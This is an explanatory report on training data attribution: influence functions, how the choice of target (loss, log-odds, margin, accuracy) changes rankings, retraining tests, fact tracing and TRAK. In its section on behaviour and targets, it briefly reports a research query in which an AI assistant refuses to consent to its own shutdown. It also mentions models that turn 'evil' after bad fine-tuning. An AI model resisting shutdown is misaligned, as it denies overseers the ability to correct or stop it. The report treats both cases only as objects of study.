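# Choosing the Target in Training Data Attribution: Loss, Margins and Task Scores

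## What a data attribution score measures

Training data attribution traces a trained model's behaviour back to the examples in its training set. An attribution method gives each training example a score for how much it contributed to a particular behaviour. People use these scores to find mislabelled data, choose training data, and investigate why a language model produced a given output. The best-known method, the influence function, comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017) brought it into deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

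In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models and had them rank candidate answers to factual questions by likelihood. One model did not rank Prague first as the capital of the Czech Republic, but a second model trained without the sentences about Warsaw did. They think this happened because Warsaw was no longer a competing answer.

Suppose the first model answered Warsaw. Before we can say which training examples are responsible, we have to choose a number to explain. It could be the probability of the sentence "The capital of the Czech Republic is Warsaw", the ratio of that probability to the probability of the same sentence with Prague, or the share of capital-city questions that the model gets wrong. A training example can change one of these numbers without changing the others. For example, a travel article on Central European capitals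 might raise the probability of Warsaw from 30% to 36% and that of Prague from 20% to 24%. The article would make the false sentence more probable, but the ratio would still be 1.5 to 1, and the error rate would be the same because the model would still get the question wrong.

The *query* is the input, or the input together with an output, for which someone wants to explain the model's behavior. The *target* is a function that takes the model's parameters and returns one real number, and the method measures how that number depends on the training data. The *influence score* of a training example is the estimated change in the target when that example gets more weight in training. Papers use other names for the target. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) calls it the model output function, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calls it the measurement function, and Sindlinger and colleagues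 call it the observable.

### The influence function

Let the training set have n examples z₁ to zₙ, and let L(z, θ) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on example z. For a language model, the loss is minus the log-probability that the model gives to the text. Training adjusts θ to minimize the average loss over the n examples.

The derivation starts by giving one example z a little extra weight ε. Let θ(ε) be the parameters that training would then reach:

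θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At ε = 0 this is the actual model. Setting ε = 1/n amounts to adding another copy of z, and setting ε = −1/n amounts to deleting z.

Next comes the shift in the parameters. At a minimum the gradient (the list of slopes, one per parameter) is zero, and this holds for every ε:

(1/n) Σᵢ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε = 0 gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0, or

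dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here H is the curvature matrix, the second derivatives of the average training loss.

Finally, the chain rule carries this shift over to the target f:

score(z) = df/dε = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

with every term evaluated at the trained parameters. Read from the right, ∇L(z) gives the direction in which z pulls on the model. The inverse curvature H⁻¹ accounts for the resistance of the rest of the training set: parameters move a long way where the average loss is flat and barely at all where it is steep. And ∇f picks out the part of the movement that matters for the target.

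The middle factor, H⁻¹, can change whether a training example scores as helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and scored the training images for their effect on one test image of a 7. When they left out H⁻¹, every 7 in the training set scored as helpful and every 1 as harmful. When they included it, many of the 7s scored as harmful because they looked so unlike the test image that they made the model less likely to classify it as a 7.

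The formula is easy to check by hand for a model with a single parameter. Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, with loss ½(θ − z)². Training sets θ to the mean, 3, and H is 1. For the example 6, the loss gradient is 3 − 6 = −3, so extra weight on it pushes θ up at a rate of 3. This shift is the same whatever the target, but the example's score depends on which target we choose. If the target is θ itself, the score is 3. If it is the loss at a test value of 2, the score is also 3, because moving up takes θ further from 2. If it is the loss at a test value of 5, the score is −6.

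The target f therefore enters only through the first factor. The curvature matrix and the gradient on the right come from training and do not change with the target. The derivation requires f to have a gradient, but f does not have to be the training loss or even resemble it. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) write the formula for any measurable quantity, then use the log-probability of a specified completion given a prompt.

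Because of this structure, adding a second target also takes fairly little extra compute. Grosse and colleagues compute H⁻¹∇f once per query, then take its dot product with the gradient of each training example. Since the training gradients don't depend on the query, one pass over them can serve dozens of queries.

Koh and Liang derived these results for a loss with a single, well-behaved minimum. The loss of a large neural network has no such minimum, and its curvature matrix is far too big to invert, so researchers use an approximation of the matrix. How closely the resulting scores match retraining is a separate problem from the choice of target.

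### Signs and scales

In this report, a positive score always means that the training example raises the target. Such an example helps the model if the target is the log-probability of the correct answer, but hurts it if the target is the loss on that answer.

Papers differ on what a positive score means, which makes their scores easy to misread. Koh and Liang take the loss on a test point as the target and keep the minus sign, so their positive scores mark harmful examples. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) states this reading explicitly. Grosse and colleagues also keep the minus sign, but their target is a log-probability, so their positive scores mark supporting examples. Sindlinger and colleagues use the loss but estimate the effect of *removing* an example, which cancels the minus sign. A positive score then means that the loss would rise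 without the example, so the example helped. Park and colleagues describe their score as the effect of up-weighting but print the formula without a minus sign, which, read literally, gives the effect of down-weighting. Before comparing two papers, it helps to check whether the target goes up or down as the model improves, and whether the score describes adding or removing an example.

Many papers also rescale the scores. Sindlinger and colleagues scale every gradient to unit length after the curvature correction, so that a few examples with huge gradients can't dominate the ranking. They suspect that this is why fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." ranked near the top for factual queries, since a single mention weighs more in a very short text. After such a step, the size of a score no longer estimates a change in the target, and the ranking can differ from the unscaled one even when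 the target is the same. A difference in target is therefore only one possible reason why two papers find different influential examples.

### Retraining instead of differentiating

The influence function estimates the result of leave-one-out retraining without running it. Leave-one-out retraining deletes one example, trains the model again and measures how much the target changes. The formula predicts a change of −score/n. In the toy case above, it predicts that deleting the 6 will lower θ by 1, from 3 to 2, but retraining gives 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2. The prediction is off because the formula assumes a small change to the data, and deleting one of three examples is a large one.

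With more data, the predicted changes in loss can match the actual changes very closely. Koh and Liang found this when they deleted, one at a time, the 500 training images with the largest scores for a handwritten digit that a simple classifier had got wrong.

Leave-one-out needs a full training run for each example, which rules it out for a large language model. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) also stresses that two runs on identical data can produce different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. The effect of a single deletion can easily be too small to detect against that variation. One remedy is to average the target over many runs. Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix all the randomness and ask the slightly different question of how this particular model would have turned out on other data.

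A second kind of retraining removes many examples at once and estimates each one's contribution statistically. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They recorded the target for each classifier on a given test image, then fitted a linear regression that predicts the target from 50,000 zeros and ones marking which training images the classifier had seen. A training image's score is its coefficient in this regression, and a positive score means the target tends to be higher when the image is in the training set.

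This method needs no gradient, so in principle it works for any target we can evaluate, and the same pool of models can be used for every test image. But training the pool takes a lot of computation. Ilyas and colleagues report training 40,000 models a day on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors. At that speed, their pool took about a week, even though the networks were tiny and trained in 17 seconds each.

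Random subsets also supply the usual test of cheaper methods, the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which Park and colleagues introduced. For one query and one target it works like this:

1. Draw m random subsets of the training set, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record the target.
3. For each subset, add up the influence scores of the examples in it. This sum is the method's prediction.
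4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the m recorded targets and the m predictions.

Papers report the average over queries. A value of 1 means the scores put the retrained models in the right order, and 0 means they carry no information about the order. Park and colleagues find that 100 to 500 models are enough for a stable estimate.

Ilyas and Engstrom dropped random 1% subsets from the training data of an image classifier, with the test loss as target. With the randomness fixed, earlier methods reached an LDS of about 0.25, while their own method, which computes the exact gradient of the target with respect to the data weights through the whole training run, reached 0.96. When the randomness isn't fixed, noise in the recorded targets may account for part of a low LDS. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained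 several models per subset and averaged the results, and the LDS of several existing methods rose as they added repeats.

Two features of the LDS matter for the choice of target. First, it assumes that effects add up, so that the effect of removing a set of training examples is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption openly for its library of attribution tools. Duplicates are an obvious exception. If two identical sentences teach a model the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing, while deleting both removes the fact. Second, an LDS is specific to one target. The same list of scores can predict one number well and another badly, so a high LDS for test loss does not guarantee a high LDS for accuracy.

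### Behaviour, target and stand-in

So far, the target has meant whatever the researcher wanted to know. In practice, attribution often involves three things that papers tend to conflate: the behaviour a person cares about, the number that expresses it (the target), and the function whose gradient goes into the formula. That function may be a stand-in for a target that has no usable gradient of its own.

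*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates the behaviour from the target unusually clearly. The behaviour is a language model's grasp of English grammar. The natural target is accuracy, meaning how often the model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. One such pair is "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". But a tiny change in the parameters almost never changes which sentence is more probable, so accuracy has a gradient of zero almost everywhere and jumps at the points where a pair flips. When the gradient is zero, the formula gives every training sentence a score of zero.

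So Dai and colleagues differentiate a smoother function, the average of −log σ(m) over the pairs, where m is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The gradient of this function weights each pair by σ(−m), which is 0.5 when the model is undecided, about 0.05 at m = 3, and about 0.95 at m = −3. Pairs that the model already gets right by a wide margin therefore get little weight, whereas all pairs count equally toward accuracy.

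For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, Dai and colleagues deleted the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the construction in question, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained from scratch and measured plain accuracy on pairs they had kept out of the scoring. Accuracy fell further than after the deletion of similar random sentences for all 15 phenomena, by a median of about 12 extra percentage points, so the stand-in did find sentences that matter for the target. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 points, and this variation may be due as much to the constructions as to the stand-in.

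The quantity that is differentiated can be much further from the target. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) studies models that turn "evil" after training on, for example, bad medical advice. Its target is a grade from 0 to 100 that another language model gives to the answers, but it differentiates the activity inside the trained model along a direction that is supposed to represent the trait. The grade is based on finished answers, whereas the activity is measured in the middle of the network, and only experiments can establish that the grade and the activity change together.

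Even without a stand-in, the target can be narrower than the behavior of interest. In one query from Grosse and colleagues, an AI assistant refuses to consent to its own shutdown. They differentiate the log-probability of that reply directly, so the target and the function in the formula are the same. But the target covers only that particular paragraph, and a model could resist shutdown in many other words.

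Retraining can reveal that a stand-in tracks the target poorly if the experimenter measures the target itself in the retrained models, as Dai and colleagues did with accuracy. If the target is the only measure used to grade those models, though, retraining can't reveal that the target itself is a poor choice. To find that out, someone has to examine the models' behavior and judge whether the target reflects it.

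## Prediction loss as the target

The most common target is the loss on the query: the function that training minimises, evaluated on the output that someone wants to explain. For a classifier with input x and correct class y, it is

loss = −log p(y | x)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 when the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 when that probability is 0.01.

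A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. For a prompt x and a completion c with tokens c₁ to c_T, the loss is

loss = −Σₜ log p(cₜ | x, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁) = −log p(c | x)

The two forms are equal because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Grosse and colleagues use the log-probability instead, which only flips the sign of the scores.

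### Summing, averaging and leaving out the prompt

Some researchers average the loss over tokens instead of summing it. For a single query, this doesn't change the ranking of training examples, because it divides every score by the same number of tokens, T. The choice matters when one target covers several queries. In a sum, a 50-token answer usually outweighs a 5-token answer, while averaging over each answer's tokens first gives the two similar weight.

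Grosse and colleagues sum the loss rather than average it because their approximation of the curvature matrix depends on a property that the averaged loss lacks. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, divide each score by the loss of the whole completion to compare completions of different lengths. This also does not change the ranking within a query.

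Including the prompt in the target is a bigger change. The log-probability of prompt x and completion c together is log p(x) + log p(c | x). The influence formula is linear in the target, so a training example's score for the whole text is its score for the prompt plus its score for the completion. An example could then rank first just by making the prompt more probable. Grosse et al. and Ruis et al. both avoid this by scoring only the completion.

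### Why loss became the default

The use of prediction loss as the target goes back to Koh and Liang. Zhu and Cangelosi still present Koh and Liang's method with a loss target in their 2025 review, and Sindlinger and colleagues note that most earlier attribution work uses the query loss.

Prediction loss is a convenient target because it has a gradient, unlike accuracy, and the training code already computes it. It also works for any text, whereas a contrast requires someone to pick a second output for comparison.

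Researchers who care about accuracy often use the loss as a proxy. Ruis and colleagues do this, but they knew of no earlier work showing that influence functions also predict the accuracy of generated text. They tested this on a model with 7 billion parameters by deleting fine-tuning documents according to their influence on the loss and then retraining. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they deleted the same number of documents at random.

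### What else makes a text probable

A loss target shows which training examples made a specific text more or less probable, but a text can become more probable for reasons that have little to do with the behaviour of interest.

A loss target can favor passages that merely share wording with the model's reply. In the shutdown query from Grosse and colleagues, the assistant replies that it "would prefer to continue existing and learning". For an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages included one about Anglican churches in colonial America and one about a government with "no right to continue existing". They shared a few words with the reply and almost nothing else. For a 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's crew says goodbye to a computer named Hal. The target was the same for both models, so a loss target doesn't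 always pick up surface wording, but nothing in it prevents this.

Loss gradients can also reflect the format of an example. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve attribution methods on 35 fine-tuned models. In sets of examples with similar loss gradients, they often found a shared structure or way of completing the task, despite little overlap in keywords. Some sets mixed safety refusals with questions about the model's knowledge cutoff date. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) had a similar problem tracing facts with TrackStar, their large-scale variant of the influence function. It kept retrieving passages that resembled the question template, so they adjusted the curvature matrix to give less weight to what the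 queries had in common.

A model can also answer a factual question correctly by guessing from a name. When Chang and colleagues asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, their model correctly answered Addis Ababa. The top passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a political scientist who campaigned on Ethiopian human rights. The model may have guessed the city from the name.

Finally, long training passages tend to have large gradients, because the gradient adds up contributions from every token. Chang and colleagues found that, without rescaling, the top ten passages included one that stated the fact for only 1.5% of facts. Scaling the gradients to unit length raised this to 39%. But rescaling can favour very short texts. In one of Sindlinger and colleagues' factual experiments, 22% of the top-ranked sentences had no finite verb.

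### One completion, token by token

Grosse and colleagues use the prompt "The first President of the United States was" with the completion "George Washington." The loss counts the completion's full stop like any other token, so it measures more than the model's knowledge of the first president.

Suppose we compare two training documents, a history book that names the first president and a quiz sheet full of short answers that end in full stops. With made-up numbers, the arithmetic looks like this:

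| Token | Probability | Loss | Change in log-probability from history book | Change in log-probability from quiz sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George | 0.60 | 0.51 | +0.02 | 0 |
| Washington | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| full stop | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0 | +0.03 |
| Whole completion | 0.18 | 1.72 | +0.02 | +0.03 |

The quiz sheet ranks above the history book, even though it doesn't help the model predict the name. If we drop the full stop from the target, the history book ranks higher.

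After "George", the model gives "Washington" a probability p close to 1, so that token hardly matters. Its log-probability can rise by at most 0.01, and its gradient is small because it includes a factor of 1 − p. The ranking therefore depends on the tokens with lower probabilities, which may be punctuation or a choice between two phrasings. Longer answers can contain more of these tokens. When Ruis and colleagues asked for the tallest mountain and its height, the completion they scored also mentioned the Himalayas, which were not part of the question.

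### Fact tracing

Fact tracing is a practical test of loss targets. The researcher takes a fact the model has learned and checks whether the top-ranked training examples state it.

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, built the first quantitative benchmark for this task. They fine-tuned the language model mT5 on Wikipedia sentences with annotated facts, then kept the facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. For each fact, they ranked a pool containing every sentence that stated the fact and up to 300 distractors. They used TracIn, an influence method that sums the dot products of loss gradients at several points in training and uses no curvature matrix. The target was the loss averaged over the answer's tokens.

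The baseline for TracIn was BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 does not use the model. Both methods were scored by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average across queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence. On a scale of 0 to 100, BM25 scored 78, while TracIn scored 62 with gradients from the pretrained model and 49 with gradients from the fine-tuned one.

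When Akyürek and colleagues added the end-of-output token to the target, the pretrained model's MRR fell by about 25 points. They put the drop down to the model's original training, in which it had to predict several answers in one output, so stopping after one was unusual.

BM25 led partly because the queries and the correct sentences shared many words, and perhaps also because mT5 had already partly learned some of the facts, which leaves less of a gradient to trace. So the researchers also tested the methods on invented facts about entities with names like "entity-3300", with the number written in Roman numerals in some sentences. On these, TracIn scored a perfect 100 and BM25 scored 88.

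Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison at a much larger scale. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a web corpus of 365 million passages, and traced 5,415 facts. One experiment searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences with annotated facts. The other searched all of C4 and used a second language model to judge whether a passage stated the fact. About 13% of the passages that this second model accepted did not state the fact.

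They also measured influence more directly, using what they call a tail-patch. They trained the finished model for one step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then averaged this change over the top ten passages for each fact.

| Searched text | Method | MRR (0 to 1) | Facts with a correct passage in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability |
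|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | BM25 | 0.592 | 77% | +0.41% |
| Wikipedia | TrackStar | 0.365 | 50% | +0.90% |
| Wikipedia | Annotated correct sentences | – | – | +0.52% |
| C4 | BM25 | 0.687 | 85% | +0.83% |
| C4 | TrackStar | 0.338 | 52% | +2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more. They even raised it more than the Wikipedia sentences that the dataset's automatic labels marked as stating the fact.

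The tail-patch suits TrackStar, since a gradient-based score roughly estimates the effect of one training step. It also measures the effect of an extra step at the end of training, when training again on a fact the model has already learned changes little. The results fit this explanation. For facts the model already got right, the annotated sentences raised the probability by 0.32%, while TrackStar's sentences raised it by 0.69%. For facts it got wrong, the figures were much closer in proportion, at 1.10% and 1.42%.

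Chang and colleagues compared the loss with two other functions on the Wikipedia sentences, using a simpler version of TrackStar, but the experiment gives little evidence about whether a different target would find different passages. The results were close, with an MRR of 0.295 for the loss, 0.293 for the log-odds of each token and 0.288 for its logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability. However, they multiplied each token's gradient by a factor that converts a change in the function back into a change in the loss, so the experiment compares different ways of computing influence on the loss. For the log-odds, the chain rule makes the result identical to the loss gradient, so the two should agree apart from numerical noise. For the logit, the conversion leaves out the logits of all the other tokens.

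Ruis and colleagues found a similar gap between influence and stated facts. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by influence for two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and searched the top 500 for the answer to each of 40 factual questions per model. They found the answer for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger model's. They attribute the lower figure to more obscure questions, such as the year in which the Beinecke Library opened. Both figures may also be low because the 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, so some answers may have been missing. In addition, the questions were chosen so that the models got half of them wrong. Many of the scored completions therefore contained a wrong answer, which a document with the right answer is less likely to make more probable.

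### Influencing a fact and stating it

A training example can make an answer more probable without containing it, so not every retrieved passage that omits the fact should count as an error. For the query "Disneyland is named after", TrackStar's top passage stated that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw, which could plausibly teach a model that places are often named after people. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage stated that he was born in Amsterdam, and a model could infer the language from that.

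Such indirect support seems common. In Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, 66% of the top-ten sentences named only one of the two entities in a fact, such as Paris without France, and 19% named both.

A text can also state a fact and have little influence on the model's prediction of it. Grosse and colleagues found that influence dropped to almost zero when the phrase related to the completion came before the phrase related to the prompt. So a sentence that mentions George Washington first and the first presidency second may have little influence when the prompt mentions the first presidency and the completion is George Washington, even though it states the same fact. Ruis and colleagues saw something similar with arithmetic. For 13 of 20 problems, their sample contained documents with the answer to one of the steps, but these documents weren't among the 500 most influential.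 For questions about the slope of a line, by contrast, the top 100 often included code or formulas that show how to calculate a slope.

A search tool is better for finding where a statement appears in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes one that matches segments of a model's output word for word against trillions of training tokens in real time. The tool can't show that the model would have answered differently without a matching document.

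Still, indirect influence can't explain every odd result. When Chang and colleagues traced the answer that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, the highest-scoring passage was an ad for a podcast about comics and films. They treat cases like this as noise, and they think long or repetitive passages can get high scores from many weak similarities. Counting the passages that state the fact can't separate this noise from real indirect support, because both count as misses. A researcher can tell them apart only by training on the passage, or retraining without it, and checking whether the answer's probability changes.

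## Logits, log-odds and margins

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then turns these scores into probabilities. A language model does the same for every token in its vocabulary. Many attribution papers build their target from the logits instead of using the loss. For a single query, this often leaves the ranking of training examples unchanged, but in other cases an example that counts as harmful under the loss can count as helpful under the logit-based target.

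Let g be the logit of the correct class, and let w₁, w₂ and so on be the logits of the wrong classes. The probability of the correct class is

p = exp(g) / (exp(g) + Σⱼ exp(wⱼ))

Three common targets are:

- logit = g
- log-odds = log(p/(1 − p)) = g − log Σⱼ exp(wⱼ)
- margin = g − maxⱼ wⱼ

The two forms of the log-odds are equal because p and 1 − p have the same denominator, which cancels. The code for TRAK computes the second form, which avoids rounding problems when p is close to 1.

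The term log Σⱼ exp(wⱼ) is a soft version of the maximum. It is at least as large as the highest wrong logit and exceeds that logit by at most the logarithm of the number of wrong classes. With two classes there is only one wrong logit, so the log-odds and the margin are equal.

With three or more classes, the log-odds and the margin differ. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, the log-odds are log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 and the margin is log(0.6/0.3) = 0.69. Their signs can also differ, because the margin is positive whenever the correct class is the most probable, but the log-odds are positive only when its probability is above 0.5. If the probabilities are instead 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the margin is 0.13 and the log-odds are −0.41. The gap can be much larger in a language model. If the correct token has a probability of 0.2 and 49,999 other tokens share the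 rest equally, the log-odds are −1.4 and the margin is 9.4.

Papers don't always keep the names apart. Park and colleagues, for instance, label the log-odds a margin in their description of TRAK.

### What a single logit leaves out

The probability of a class depends on its logit relative to the logits of the other classes. Suppose some training data raises the logit of class A from 2 to 3 and the logit of its only rival, B, from 1 to 5. A's probability drops from 73% to 12%, but with A's logit as the target, this data would still score as supporting A.

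Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so an example can also get a high score for a shift that has no effect on the output. Changes to earlier layers can produce such a shift, but plain gradient steps on the last layer alone can't, because the changes they make to a query's logits add up to zero.

*DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) takes the logit of one class as its target and describes the question as why the network thinks the input *might* belong to that class. This is a reasonable use of a single logit, as long as nobody reads the scores as reasons why the network chose that class over the others. However, the influence function used for comparison differentiates the loss on the class, which depends on all the logits, so some of the disagreement between the methods could come from the difference in target.

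### Loss and log-odds for a single query

Call the log-odds f. Since p = 1/(1 + exp(−f)), the loss is

L = −log p = log(1 + exp(−f))

Differentiating with respect to f gives

dL/df = −exp(−f) / (1 + exp(−f)) = −(1 − p)

and the chain rule carries this over to the parameters:

∇L = −(1 − p) ∇f

The two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so in the influence formula, each training example's score for the loss is −(1 − p) times its score for the log-odds. This factor depends on the query and is the same for every training example. The example that raises the log-odds most therefore also lowers the loss most, and the rest of the ranking matches too.

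The probability p gives this ranking too, because ∇p = p(1 − p) ∇f.

This result holds only when the query has a one-token answer, there is a single set of parameters, and the curvature matrix doesn't depend on the target. It also fails if p is so close to 1 that the computer rounds 1 − p to zero, because every score for the loss is then zero, while the log-odds still give a ranking.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same identity and shows that the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the logits always has a length between 1 and √2, however confident the model is. The gradient of the loss, by contrast, shrinks to zero as p approaches 1.

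One experiment seems to contradict the identity. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026), which attributes a model's output to tokens in the prompt rather than to training examples, reports a rank correlation of only 0.47 between the scores for a token's log-probability and those for its probability. The scores for the raw logit correlate at 0.57 with those for the log-probability and at 0.62 with those for the probability. The logit has a different gradient, so its scores should differ. But the gradient of the probability is p times the gradient of the log-probability, and multiplying by a positive constant can't change a ranking. Some other step must cause the difference between those two rankings, perhaps averaging gradients over several versions of the input, each with its own p.

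### Adding up queries, tokens and checkpoints

When a target sums several predictions, each prediction has its own factor of 1 − p, so the factors no longer drop out. The table shows the weight on the gradient of a query's log-odds for each target. Expected accuracy here means the chance that an answer sampled from the model is correct, which is p for a one-token answer.

| Target | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
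|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss (ignoring the minus sign) | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Expected accuracy | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |

A loss target mostly reflects the queries that the model gets badly wrong, while expected accuracy mostly reflects those on which it is undecided. The log-odds weight all queries equally, including those where the model is already almost certain. For a choice between two options, the weight σ(−m) that Dai and colleagues put on each pair of sentences is the factor 1 − p.

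Suppose one query has p = 0.5 and another has p = 0.99, and extra weight on a training example raises the log-odds of the first by 0.01 and lowers the log-odds of the second by 0.1.

| | Query at p = 0.5 | Query at p = 0.99 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log-odds | +0.01 | −0.1 | −0.09 |
| Change in loss | −0.005 | +0.001 | −0.004 |
| Change in expected accuracy | +0.0025 | −0.001 | +0.0015 |

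The example lowers both the total loss and the total log-odds, so it helps as measured by loss but does harm as measured by log-odds. Expected accuracy agrees with the loss here, but it doesn't have to. If the confident query had been at p = 0.01 instead, its weight in the loss would have been 100 times its weight in expected accuracy.

The same thing happens within one answer. In the earlier example of "George Washington.", the loss gives the full stop 70 times the weight of the surname, while a sum of log-odds over tokens would weight them equally. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) uses the average log-odds over tokens when applying TRAK to language models.

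The choice of target also affects how much each checkpoint contributes to a TracIn score. TracIn sums gradient products from several points in training, and p usually rises along the way. If p goes from 0.1 at an early checkpoint to 0.99 at the last one, the factor of 1 − p in the loss gradient gives the early checkpoint 90 times the weight of the last, apart from any difference in learning rate. A log-odds target has no such factor, so the two targets can rank training examples differently even for a single one-token query.

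### Confident tokens in the training documents

A training document's gradient is also a sum over many tokens, and each token's gradient includes its own factor of 1 − p. Yu and colleagues tested what happens without this factor. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that returns the same token for every input, so they knew exactly which documents had taught each fact. Every query had a one-token answer. They used the log-odds of that answer as the target throughout and changed only the gradient of the training documents.

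In one setting, 50 documents stated each fact and an equal number of distractors copied the wording of the queries. The researchers ranked documents by the dot product of gradients and measured the share of the 50 correct documents that appeared in the top 50. This share was 1% with loss gradients and 35% with log-odds gradients. Loss gradients restricted to the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document gave 30%, and log-odds gradients with the same restriction gave 100%.

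A second task, with invented rules for sorting objects into queues, shows where the difference comes from. Loss gradients gave the highest scores to the names of the objects, while log-odds gradients gave them to the words for the outcome. Switching from loss to log-odds moved one relevant document from rank 1,499 out of 1,500 to rank 12.

Strictly speaking, the new scores don't estimate the effect of giving a document more weight, because the model was trained on the loss. Dropping the factor 1 − p makes a token at p = 0.99 count 100 times as much as it did in the last steps of training. Yet the new scores did better in a retraining test on the fact-tracing data from Akyürek and colleagues. When Yu and colleagues removed the largest number of documents that TRAK ranked highest, accuracy on the facts dropped by 8% with the standard scores and by 40% with the log-odds version.

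A plausible explanation is that removing the documents could have kept the model from learning the fact, an effect the gradient at the end of training doesn't capture. Even if that explanation is wrong, the result is evidence about how to score training documents and doesn't show that log-odds are a better target for the query.

### Margins and the closest rival

The gradient of the margin can point in a different direction from the gradients of the loss and the log-odds, so using the margin can change the ranking of training examples even for a single query. The log-odds compare the correct class with all the wrong ones, each weighted by its share of the remaining probability, whereas the margin uses only the strongest wrong class.

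Suppose a model gives classes A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on a query whose correct class is A. On a training example labeled C, it gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Extra weight on this example raises the logit for C and lowers the logits for A and B. For C, the push is 1 minus its probability, and for A and B, it is the negative of their probabilities. The pushes on A, B and C are therefore (−0.3, −0.5, +0.8).

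To keep the example simple, leave out the curvature matrix and let only the last layer change. If the query and the training example have similar features going into that layer, the query's logits move in proportion to the same three numbers. Per unit of this movement, the targets change as follows:

| Target | Calculation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Loss on A | 0.3 + (0.6 × −0.3) + (0.3 × −0.5) + (0.1 × 0.8) | +0.05 |
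| Log-odds of A | −0.3 − (0.75 × −0.5) − (0.25 × 0.8) | −0.125 |
| Margin of A over B | −0.3 − (−0.5) | +0.2 |

The loss rises and the log-odds fall, so the example is harmful by both measures. The change in loss is 0.4 times the size of the change in log-odds, a factor of 1 − p. The margin grows, so the same example is helpful when the margin is the target.

Both answers are right. After a tenth of this movement, A's probability falls from 60% to 59.7%, B's falls from 30% to 29.2%, and C's rises from 10% to 11.1%. The model has become less sure of A, but A's lead over B has grown. The margin is therefore the right target for explaining why the model chose A over B, while the log-odds or the loss is the right one for explaining why it was 60% sure.

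The strongest rival in a margin can change from one model to the next. For an image of a cat, it might be "dog" in one retrained classifier and "frog" in another, so their margins compare different pairs of classes. The margin's gradient also jumps where two rivals tie. Choosing a fixed rival in advance avoids both problems, and the same idea extends to contrasts between whole sentences.

### How TRAK uses the log-odds

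Park and colleagues chose the log-odds for TRAK because this lets them treat the training of a neural network as logistic regression, a simple classifier whose logit is a weighted sum of its inputs. Statisticians have long had a good formula for how a logistic regression's prediction changes when they drop one training example. The loss in logistic regression is log(1 + exp(−f)), where f is the logit in favour of the correct label. The loss of a classifier with any number of classes has exactly this form if f is the log-odds of the correct class. Treating every pair of classes as its own problem instead would create about a million problems for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

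TRAK then works as follows:

1. Replace f with a straight-line approximation around the trained parameters. The network becomes a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of f.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to shorten it from millions of numbers to a few thousand. This roughly preserves the dot products between gradients.
3. Apply a simplified version of the formula for leaving out one example.
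4. Repeat this for several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and average the results.
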